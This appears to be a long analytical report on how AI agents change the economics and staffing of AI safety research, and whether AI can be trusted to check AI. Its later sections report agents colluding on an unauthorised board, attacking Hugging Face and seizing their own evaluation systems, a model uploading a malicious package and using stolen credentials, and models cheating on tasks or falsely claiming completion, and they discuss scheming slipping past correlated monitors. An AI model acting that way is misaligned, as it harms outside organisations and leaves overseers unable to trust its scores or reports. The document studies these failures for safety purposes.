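The weakest part of the case is the assumption that automated work needs little human attention. Reviewers have to separate incorrect patches from correct ones, and in open-source security, AI agents have added to the human workload by finding flaws faster than maintainers fix them.

Human talent could stay scarce despite automation if people become the limiting input. This requires that some tasks still need people, that projects cannot be finished without those tasks, that few people can do them, and that the results remain valuable as they become more plentiful. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers do matrix algebra almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

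Some tasks still need people today, though nobody knows for how long. Employers report a shortage of supervisors, which suggests that few people can do these tasks. It is less certain that projects need them. A maintainer can't safely release a patch that nobody has checked, but Anthropic's agents made up for a lack of research taste by trying 150 methods. The cases for and against continued scarcity can also both hold within one team, for different people.

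### How much partial automation speeds up the work

The earlier formula for the gain from automation, 1/(1 − *p*), ignores the time that agents take. If agents do their share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, if *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 10, a job that took 100 hours now takes 40 hours of human work and 6 of agent work, so the speed-up is 100/46, or about 2.2. Even infinitely fast agents could not raise it above 2.5, the limit given by the earlier formula.

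Human work now takes up 87% of the time. Doubling the agents' speed again would raise output by only 7%, while doubling the number of people on the human tasks would raise it by 77%, if they can divide the work without delays. Before automation, doubling the number of people on those tasks would have raised output by 25%, so in this example automation roughly triples the benefit of doubling them.

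If agents could take over 80% of capability research at the same speed, that field would work about 3.6 times as fast, a speedup about 1.6 times that of safety research. With infinitely fast agents, this ratio would rise to two, so better agents alone would widen the gap. To keep up when *s* is 10, safety teams would have to automate 80% of their own work or find 82% more capacity for the tasks agents cannot do. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published *p* for either field.

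In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a formula of the same form for two parts of an AI training process. If agents improve only one part, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, because the other part ends up using nearly all the computing power. They call this a growth spurt. Safety research might have one too, with a burst of experimental results followed by a long wait for people who can interpret them.

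### Substitutes and complements

The speed-up formula treats every task as indispensable. In practice, a team can often do more of what has become cheap and less of what is expensive. Economists describe how well this works with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a·M^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is research output, *M* is AI work, *H* is human work and *a* is the weight of AI work. The parameter ρ can be at most 1 and sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the function becomes M^a·H^(1 − a).

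Suppose AI work and human work start at one unit each with equal weight, and AI work then increases tenfold. The table shows the effect on output and on the marginal product of human work, which is the extra output from a little more human work. The last column shows the share of output that people would receive if each input earned its marginal product. The elasticities of 0.5 and 5 come from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

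| AI work and human work are | Output rises to | Marginal product of human work rises to | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 91% |
| In between (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 50% |
| Substitutes (σ = 5) | 5.1 times | 1.4 times | 14% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 times | No change | 9% |

The marginal product of human work does not fall in any row, and it cannot fall in this function. It equals (1 − a)·(Y/H)^(1 − ρ). More AI work raises *Y* without changing *H*, so the marginal product rises or, if AI and human work are perfect substitutes, stays the same. People's share of the total can still shrink a great deal. An hour of a researcher's time can be worth more than before even if machines produce most of the research.

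Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks across the economy are complements, which they call "weak links", so even infinite output of some tasks gives finite total output. In one of their simulations, a small set of tasks stays human for ever and labour's share of income eventually rises to 100%. In another, machines take over every task and labour's share falls to zero. Output per person is nearly the same in both for 75 years, so no one could tell from the early effects of automation which future was coming.

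Their results are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how far each sector had automated. Bayesian Investor (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and extends a century-old trend in which the last tasks are slow to automate, whereas AI may be much more general than earlier machines. This objection is stronger for a single research field than for a whole economy. Safety research doesn't include physical work like harvesting crops or washing patients, and one improvement in AI judgement could affect most of the tasks that people still do.

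### How human work could lose value

In a model with separate tasks, automation can leave some people without work. Suppose a project needs equal amounts of ten tasks, and ten people do one each. Agents then take over six of the tasks at almost no cost. If the six displaced people can do any of the remaining tasks, ten people share four tasks and output rises 2.5 times, as in the speed-up formula. If none of them can, four people do four tasks as before, output does not rise, and the other six have nothing to do. If two can retrain, output rises 1.5 times. The large gains from partial automation therefore depend on whether people can move to the remaining work.

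Moving may also lower their pay, because more people then compete for fewer tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), this crowding pushes wages down while better machines push them up. When tasks are complements, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stop growing.

AI could also take over the human tasks themselves. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a production function in which AI simply adds to the supply of labour:

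Y = K^α·(H + φA)^(1 − α)

*A* is the amount of AI, and φ is the number of units of human labour that each unit of AI replaces. *K* is capital, which for a research team could be computing power. If α is 0.3 and combined labour grows tenfold while *K* stays the same, the marginal product of human work falls by half, because each researcher, human or AI, has less computing power to work with.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. Wages there converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Restrepo expects the economy to automate all "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, and perhaps to leave some less important work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes him naming the reduction of existential risks as bottleneck work that might receive computing power. On that view, the importance of safety research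 is a reason to automate it and would not keep human safety researchers scarce forever.

Finally, results can become so plentiful that each is worth less. If AI helps a tester find five times as many flaws but the price of a report falls to a tenth, the tester is more productive but earns half as much. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives two conditions for automation to raise demand for labour instead: customers must want more of the work as it gets cheaper, and human skills must be a necessary complement to the automated part.

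### Junior experimenters

Whether AI helps juniors or seniors more depends on which skill it supplies. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models a job as several tasks at which workers have different skills. In its simplest case, a job has two equally important tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at each.

Suppose a researcher's output is the square root of the product of two scores, one for running experiments and one for judging results. A junior who scores 9 and 1 produces 3, and a senior who scores 4 and 9 produces 6. If agents raise everyone's score for running experiments to 36, the junior produces 6 and the senior 18, so the senior's output goes from two times the junior's to three times. If agents instead raise everyone's score for judging results to 9, the junior produces 9 and the senior, who already scored 9, still produces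 6. These numbers are invented, but recent experiments with agents look more like the first case, since the agents run experiments well but judge their importance badly.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, to capture the common observation that agents gather the low-hanging fruit in research. Junior researchers also tend to start with easy improvements, so agents probably compete with them first. Demand for juniors could still hold up if cheaper experiments made many more questions worth asking and juniors could be trusted to direct the agents that answered them. Demand would fall faster if agents learned to plan whole projects.

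The only direct evidence is that employers expect to shift towards people who create new lines of research. There seem to be no hiring figures yet that separate the effect of AI agents on junior safety researchers from the effect of changes in funding.

### Senior research leads

Agents should make senior researchers more valuable as long as agents produce more work than anyone can judge. The two rejected NeurIPS papers support this, because the agents had done the engineering but gave up on good ideas too early. An hour of advice from a senior person might have kept them going, although nobody tested that. Meta's agent also built harder benchmarks when people gave it detailed direction.

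A senior researcher's direction seems to be worth much less on problems where a good score can measure progress. Agents in Anthropic's August study did about equally well with and without human ideas. Demand for senior researchers would fall if people built good measures for more of the field, or if AI reviewers learned to tell important results from trivial ones. Senior researchers who build those measures may be making their own research taste less valuable in the future, though they would be badly needed in the meantime.

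The shortage also includes people who make researchers more productive without doing research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the example of a head of operations, who may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Agents can handle some of the paperwork, but they are unlikely to replace someone who settles disputes and decides whom to hire.

### Vulnerability hunters

Bug hunters face the most direct competition from AI agents, because an agent's finding can fully replace theirs. Curl stopped paying for reports and still received more than it could handle, so a freelancer who finds ordinary flaws in popular open-source software has little to sell. Bug hunters may do better on systems that agents cannot easily test, such as factory equipment, or on attacks that combine a software flaw with a mistake in how an organisation works. Demand for their work would rise if AI-written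 software added flaws faster than agents removed them.

This is mostly inference, because public workforce figures do not count vulnerability hunters separately. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still favours more training in AI security, but it says the benefit depends on how models like Mythos change the work, and it calls for a good forecast.

### Reviewers and maintainers

More findings create more work for the people who check and repair them. Economists use the term "reinstatement" when automation creates new tasks for people. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists AI oversight and verification among its examples. It also cites evidence that new tasks have historically roughly offset the work automation displaced. But that is an average over long periods, and someone whose own job disappears may not benefit from the new work.

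A maintainer's time may become more valuable without anyone paying more for it. Volunteers are unpaid, and companies that rely on their software can wait for others to fund repairs. Jones also warns that weak links can bring on the risks from AI sooner, since damage to one link can do great harm. A neglected library used by thousands of products is such a link. Companies could turn this need into paid jobs by spending more, as Red Hat and IBM have promised to do.

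Better agents could reduce the need for reviewers by writing patches that are easy to verify, or by rewriting old code in languages that rule out common errors. The need for maintainers would fall more slowly, because someone has to decide what the software should do and take responsibility when it fails.

### Where future supervisors would come from

Senior researchers usually developed their judgement by doing junior work, including experiments that failed. If employers give that work to AI agents, they save money but may later run short of experienced supervisors.

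Because training takes years, employers can easily miss that hiring fewer juniors now will lead to fewer senior people later. Suppose a field has 100 senior people, 10% of whom leave each year, and 10 juniors become senior each year after five years of training. If employers halve their intake of juniors today, the number of seniors stays at 100 for five years, falls to about 80 over the next five, and eventually settles at 50. Once employers notice the decline, any new trainees they hire will need another five years to become useful as supervisors.

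Each employer has a reason to leave the training to others, because a capability team or a rival can hire away the people it trains. Safety fellowships cover part of the cost, but someone who has finished a three-month project is still far from ready to run a team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. It suggests that programmes refer promising candidates elsewhere when they cannot take them, and concludes that new programmes would be most useful if they recruited people who are already senior or filled specific gaps.

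*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies the task model to pre-doctoral research assistants in economics departments. AI can take over their routine tasks while creating more complex ones, and the net effect on demand for assistants depends on which effect is larger. This argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured whether safety researchers who start out using agents become worse supervisors.

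Juniors might develop better judgement by working with agents, since designing and judging twenty agent-run experiments gives them more practice than spending the same months debugging one. However, debugging may be how people learn what a suspicious result looks like, and Chan and colleagues worry that researchers will lose this kind of knowledge. Employers could test juniors on agent records that contain known errors, like those Meta used to test models. They could also recruit experienced people from neighbouring fields, as Anthropic did when it moved product engineers to safeguards.

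How much this matters depends on timing. If agents can replace supervisors within five years, today's trainees won't be needed in that role. If they can't, a field that stopped training people will be short of those who can tell good work from bad. Training too few people seems a worse mistake than training too many, which wastes some salaries and some years of people's careers.

### Hobbhahn's case for automating early

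Hobbhahn argues that companies will probably automate capability research whatever safety researchers do, and that safety work, which already gets fewer people, would fall further behind unless agents did more of it too. He thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine how AI turns out, and that researchers should build what tools they can before it starts rather than during it.

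The harm from waiting also compounds. If nobody uses a model that could have helped with safety work, its successor is less safe than it might have been. Hobbhahn therefore wants researchers to have a lead of at least months, so that each model can immediately help make the next one safer.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes how researchers could plan ahead for using a new AI model as a monitor. Before the model arrives, they prepare tests of whether it would collude with the models it watches or deliberately underperform. When it arrives, they run the tests and, if it passes, add it to monitoring procedures that are already in place. Most of the human work happens in advance, when time is less scarce.

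He also looks for safety methods that improve predictably with more computing power, and asks what method could use a billion dollars of computing to improve safety. To find such methods, he suggests funding small organisations with about $2.5 million each: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments, and the rest for a series of runs that each cost twice as much as the one before. If results kept improving throughout the series, the funder would pay for larger runs. In economic terms, he is trying to substitute computing power for scarce researchers.

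Readers of the post objected that automating empirical research without its theoretical foundations might speed up AI progress before anyone has a framework that still works for much smarter systems. One reader thought this especially likely for automated interpretability, since understanding a model's internals can also help make it more capable. Hobbhahn expects better AI to make most of the preparation obsolete, but values the head start that preparation gives.

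The case for automation is convincing for work that people can check and that mainly helps defence, such as monitoring and patching. It is weaker for research that would advance capability as much as safety, because automating it leaves safety no further ahead. In the speed-up formula, safety advances relative to capability only if its *p* rises faster than capability's.

### How far computing power limits the plan

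An agent can write an experiment in minutes and then wait a day for a model to train. Suppose half of the 60 automated hours in the earlier 100-hour job were spent waiting for training runs. Agents cannot speed those up, so the job takes 40 + 30 + 3 = 73 hours, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to about 1.4. Doubling the computing power would halve the wait and raise the speed-up to about 1.7.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. By this estimate the two are good substitutes, so many more AI researchers could manage with the existing computers.

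Whitfill and Wu then assumed that the useful input is the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments grow more expensive as the models grow. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity dropped to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

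Some safety research, like the short training runs in Anthropic's August study, needs little computing. But if results from small models often fail to carry over to production models, as happened with one of the April methods, researchers will have to experiment on large models and will run into the same limit on computing. Safety work gets a small share of Anthropic's research computing, so management could relax the limit for safety by reallocating chips it already has. Hobbhahn warns that this takes political support inside the company, and advises safety researchers to win it before competition for computing grows.

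Companies could learn more by asking managers a question that Cunningham and colleagues propose: how much more progress would your team make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both? If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the two separate gains add up to the joint gain. The further their sum falls short of the joint gain, the more researchers and computing power depend on each other. Asking safety and capability teams separately would take almost no effort.

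### Whether people should still enter the field

Career advice has become more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argued that most of the best ways to have an impact involved helping advanced AI go well, though it did not argue that everyone should work on AI. On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) published an article by Luisa Rodriguez that urged readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety. A month earlier, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had advised staff at AI companies to reassess their projects and to move immediately if they could do more good elsewhere.

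Qureshi summarises advice from Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, for several possible timelines, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades before AI outperforms people at most tasks. Todd wants people to take the shorter timelines seriously, describes ways to change careers within months, and thinks non-technical people can contribute in many ways.

As a rough check on the early dates, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or computers if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9% and rising. In a note on the paper, METR calls the calibration very loose and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A newcomer therefore can't count on ten years to build expertise, but has no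 good reason to assume that human work will be worthless within two years.

Other writers are less encouraging to beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that the need for junior researchers will keep falling, and Africa wants funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas. Both views are compatible with a call for more people in general, but a student who follows that general advice and seeks a junior research post may compete with hundreds of others. 80,000 Hours exists to move people into work it considers important, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that employers have jobs for them.

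Writers also disagree about whether safety researchers should work inside large companies. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's post, one commenter recommended joining a safety team at one, because automation needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Another, who was raising money for an outside group, replied that enough people already want those jobs, and that outside groups can get computing power from funders and are freer to help independent researchers. Since then, Anthropic has begun giving safety and security teams two weeks of exclusive access to its newest models, which strengthens the case for working inside, at least for research on those models.

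People who already have scarce experience probably have the best prospects. A security engineer who has repaired old industrial systems, or a manager who has run a research group, can do work that agents now make more necessary. A graduate whose main skill is running standard experiments is making a riskier choice, and would do better to look for a closely supervised job that offers practice in designing tests and checking results, even if it pays less.

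## Whether AI can be trusted to check AI: the arguments and the incident record

Human reviewers would stop being scarce if AI systems could check one another's research well enough that nobody had to repeat the check. Companies already rely on AI to monitor AI. At Anthropic, automated systems screen everything the agents on its main platform do, and people see almost none of it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on AI in the same way for safety research could lead a company to release a dangerous model believing it was safe, even if no AI system had tried to deceive anyone.

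### How honest research could clear an unsafe model

Their argument begins with a simplified version of the companies' plan. People first confirm that one agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 and its human colleagues then study Agent 1 and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. The plan depends on each agent being only slightly more capable than the one that helped assess it.

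Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of clearing a scheming model. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one new model every six weeks, ten generations would take a little over a year. After the first mistake, a scheming model would help write the later assessments, making them less reliable.

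The next premise is that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal activity. They must then judge how much they can infer from these results about the model they want to release, and they have no score to check that judgement against.

Someone also has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But all ten might assume the same theory of how a model's persona governs its behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong. An overall assessment that treated the papers as independent would then be far too confident, even if each paper had stated its uncertainty correctly.

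The last premise is that people may not notice these errors. Developers train agents partly on human ratings, so if people consistently misjudge some kind of research, the agents learn to misjudge it in the same way. People with the same weakness then review the agents' work. Alignment researchers may have no safe experiment that would expose the shared mistake before the developer releases the model.

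The argument depends on human errors being systematic. If reviewers made random mistakes, a company could hire more reviewers and the mistakes would tend to cancel out. Bowkis and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or pursued fruitless ones for years. They add that psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test, has corrected its errors less well than physics. This evidence makes systematic error in alignment research plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such errors would occur.

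One reply is that human safety researchers would make such mistakes too, and a company that refused AI help would still have to decide whether to release its next model. The fallibility of human science is a reason to distrust every safety assessment, but it is an argument against automation only if AI errors are more common or harder to spot than human ones.

### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

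Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents' mistakes will be harder to spot, for five reasons. The most important is probably optimisation pressure. When developers train an agent on human approval, they remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones that people miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the agent's work is much better, but 20 kinds of mistake remain and reviewers can't recognise any of them.

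Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give the file for a test of scheming a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it.

A third reason is that AI-run research is more correlated. Many agents share the same parameters, data and training process, so a second agent's opinion is less independent than a second person's would be.

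The fourth reason is that AI agents would write far more than people could read. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through about 100 million words. That ratio is roughly 10,000 to 1, and Lermen expects it to approach a million to 1 by 2030 if the number of agents grows with computing power.

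People can check a sample of the records instead of reading them all, as financial auditors do with receipts, but sampling works much better for common errors than for rare ones. If one record in a thousand contains a serious error, someone who reads 1,000 random records has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If one in a million does, the chance is 0.1%. To find rare errors, people depend on an automated system to choose which records they read. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds go well.

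Finally, an AI-written argument about a superintelligent system may use concepts that people cannot follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five. Wen and colleagues found most of their agents' ideas simple, but the records of the Arcadia Impact runs became harder to read as the agents kept working.

Current models make errors that make their work look better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of cases. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The experts who reviewed the two agent-written NeurIPS papers also easily saw what was wrong with them. However, reviewers can only report the errors they found, so these cases provide little evidence about the errors that everyone missed.

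A direct comparison would need human-written and AI-written papers with known errors, and reviewers who don't know which papers AI wrote. No such study seems to exist. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar study, in which one team has an agent put errors into a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

### Five checks with a shared blind spot

The effect of correlation is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company runs five checks on a new model, and each misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵).

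Now suppose that half of each check's 20% comes from a blind spot that all five share. In 10% of cases the fault falls in the blind spot and every check misses it. In the other 90%, each check misses it independently with a probability *q* of about 11%, which keeps the total for each check at 20%. The chance that all *n* checks miss the fault is then

P(all miss) = b + (1 − b)·qⁿ

where *b* is the chance that the fault falls in the blind spot. With *b* = 0.1 and *n* = 5, the result is just over 10%, or about 300 times the figure for independent checks. Each check, tested alone, performs exactly as well as before.

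The company's confidence should change accordingly. If it thought beforehand that the model had a 20% chance of having the fault, and all five checks passed, independent checks would reduce that to less than 0.01%. With the shared blind spot it would still be about 2.4%, or one chance in 41. (Both figures assume that the checks never raise a false alarm.)

Running more of the same checks hardly helps, because the probability of missing the fault never falls below *b*. Even a hundred checks would miss it 10% of the time. But a single reviewer who catches half of the faults in the blind spot would cut the risk from 10% to about 5%. So even a mediocre human reviewer can reduce the risk more than any number of extra AI checks, if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI. A person who reads only an AI-written summary may make the same ones.

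In practice nobody knows *b*. A company can try to estimate it by planting faults and counting how often all the checks miss them. But it can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, and those are the least likely to lie in a blind spot.

Comparing the checks two at a time can also be misleading. For example, three checks might each fail half the time, with the first two independent and the third failing exactly when the first two both pass or both fail. Any two look independent, yet all three fail together 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers may have dependencies of this kind. These dependencies may also appear suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many earlier papers had assumed models lacked.

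### Automating the checkable research first

Joe Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a central difficulty but is more hopeful about solving it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he sorts research by how people judge it. For some work, including a lot of capability research, they only need to check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they have a good record of doing this. They can judge conceptual research only by thinking about it, and progress has been much less clear in fields that depend on this, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

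Carlsmith classes a large part of alignment research as normal science. He would automate that part first, along with anything people can check by formal proof. The resulting agents could then do a huge amount of work on evaluation, such as testing ways for AI to help people judge research, studying how models behave on unfamiliar tasks, and looking for signs of scheming. Developers would automate conceptual research last, using the improved evaluation methods.

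He also distinguishes between judging research and judging the process that produced it. Reviewers can read a paper, with or without AI assistance, but he doubts that any assistance would let an average online gig worker assess new work in string theory. Developers can instead study the agent that wrote the paper. If they understand how its behaviour on checkable tasks relates to its behaviour on other tasks, they may be able to trust work they can't evaluate line by line.

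Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that the same problem slows the automation of capability research and other sciences, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve it. But he cautions that a mistake in another field may do much less harm, and that the solution might arrive only after capability research has already sped up.

His proposal is strongest where researchers can test an evaluation method against known answers. For example, they could give non-experts an AI assistant and a question that experts have settled, and see whether the non-experts get it right. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend this kind of experiment, and suggest testing agents on research that people finished after the agents' training data ended, much as Kirgis and colleagues did.

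The two papers differ most over how much of the "normal science" people can check. Anthropic's August experiment had clear scores, but a company would still have to judge whether a method that worked on a small model would also work on a much larger one after further training. Carlsmith would count most of that as ordinary scientific judgement, which people do fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues would say that scientists make such judgements well over many attempts, and that a company may get only one attempt with a sufficiently dangerous model.

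Scheming would make Carlsmith's plan harder. A scheming agent might sabotage its research or hold back good ideas, so reviewers would need much higher standards, and other fields' success with automation would be less reassuring. He also takes very seriously the risk that a company with trustworthy agents could still run out of time or give the work too little computing power and staff.

People could still be part of this process. Carlsmith describes agents that work continuously while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. The research would not have to wait for people, but a company would need enough competent evaluators to keep up with it.

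### Training on easier tasks and splitting up hard ones

Developers might not need human judgement on the hardest tasks if agents could learn good judgement from easier ones. For instance, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem closely related, and an agent that predicts test results well may have learned a lot about what makes models behave as they do.

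Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent learns only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty properly, predicting their results perfectly won't help. To confirm that the agent had learned the harder skill, someone would have to evaluate its work on the harder task, which the training was supposed to make unnecessary.

Supporters of this approach can point out that models already do well at some tasks that lack clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people are reliable judges of writing, so developers could train for it directly. They see two ways forward: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what an agent has learned, or better ways of evaluating the hard task.

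Scalable oversight aims at the second of these, with methods that let people supervise work beyond their own ability, usually by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to one step that a person can judge. If that step is false, the person can reject the claim without following the rest of the argument.

Splitting a claim into smaller questions works best when the claim rests on a chain of logic. A safety assessment more often rests on questions such as how relevant an experiment on one flawed model is to a different, more capable one. Experts may still disagree about that, however finely the question is split. Splitting would still be useful if each smaller question were easier than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

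Combining the answers is harder, because each is a probability and many depend on the same assumptions. Existing methods don't do this well, so they could repeat the mistake in the five-checks example while appearing more rigorous.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence instead. From time to time, an agent would write a few new papers that captured the findings of a large body of research. Developers would score these papers by how well a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. People would have fewer papers to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about. But a faithful summary would repeat any error shared across the original research.

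Lermen raises a more basic problem, which is that automated oversight needs an aligned overseer, and producing one is a goal of alignment research. Developers can partly avoid this circularity by using an older, weaker model that they have more reason to trust, but the wider the gap in ability, the less the overseer will understand of the stronger model's work.

### Why testing the results may not save human work

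*Automation collapse*, a forum post circulating by December 2024, argues that a company saves less human work than it seems to if it only tests the systems its agents produce and doesn't check how the agents do their research. The post ends by inviting readers to join the Safety Cases team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The post describes three levels of automation. At the first, people design a method for making AI safe and use AI to fill in the details, such as labelling the features inside a model. At the second, AI invents the method, and people check it using test results for the systems it produces. At the third, people also read and check the AI's reasoning about why the method should work.

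The post argues that the second level "collapses" into the first. People should rely on good test results only if they have good reason to believe that the whole arrangement of agents, tools and tests would expose an unsafe system. Anyone with such a reason has in effect designed a safety method in which AI fills in the details, and that method needs the same scrutiny as any other human design.

Anthropic's August experiment mostly fits the second level, since agents invented the methods, and benchmark scores determined which were better. But the researchers, not the agents, had to argue that the benchmarks measured the right behaviour, that a hidden test would reveal overfitting, and that their monitors would catch cheating.

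At the third level, people avoid the collapse but have to judge scientific arguments written by AI, some of which may be wrong in ways that are hard to demonstrate. An agent could also produce misleading evidence of danger, for example by searching through thousands of rewordings of an innocent request until one made a model misbehave. Reviewers would then have to work out whether anything similar could happen in ordinary use.

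A reader of the post put the argument more simply. People can learn whether a process is safe by examining its design in advance or by observing its output. Either way, they need an argument that connects what they see with safety, and more automation complicates that argument.

The post accepts that a well-understood automation scheme could make progress much faster. It recommends writing down the case for the scheme before using it, and then asking whether a less automated version would do. A simpler version could run on weaker models, which are available sooner and less likely to be misaligned, and it would be easier to secure and analyse.

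The argument also leaves room for large savings in human work per experiment. If people can justify a testing scheme once, agents can use it for thousands of experiments. How long the savings last depends on how often people have to revisit the justification. They might have to redo much of it when a new model recognises tests more easily or can do something its predecessor couldn't. Frontier models arrive every few weeks, so this could keep a team of specialists permanently busy.

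### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how well checks work in practice. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test's scoring software worked.

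The agents also took over the computers running their own evaluation, as Christiano and Wiblin recount in their publication of Christiano's lectures. This matters for any plan to trust agents because of their scores, because a score is no longer evidence once the agents control the system that produces it.

According to OpenAI's and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's automated checks therefore did not stop the attack, and Hugging Face raised the alarm four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. The dates do not show whether a person or a program at Hugging Face noticed it first.

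About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, so agents in the same test did not all behave alike. That is mildly encouraging for using some agents to watch others. But this variation did not prevent the attack, and a company that relied on agents to report one another would need to know how often they do so.

The case has limited bearing on alignment research. The agents were told to solve hacking problems, not to check anyone's work. They seem to have been trying to raise their score, and there is no sign that they were trying to make an unsafe model look safe. But the attack shows that a large group of agents can interfere with its own evaluation for days, which would spoil automated safety research whatever the motive.

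### Anthropic's audits and what they missed

Anthropic has published a much more detailed account of its own failures. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

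Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had found the two main faults, reckless pursuit of a task and biased reasoning about evidence, but only in milder forms. Nobody had tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added such a test. The audits failed partly because nobody had imagined this situation, so running more of the existing tests would not have helped.

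Anthropic relied heavily on automated searches to find the incidents afterwards. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

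An outside review therefore led indirectly to the discovery of the fourth case. The larger search is reassuring about this problem, but its first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it would not have picked out other kinds of misbehaviour.

People also misread the evidence at first. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Later experiments changed Anthropic's view. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

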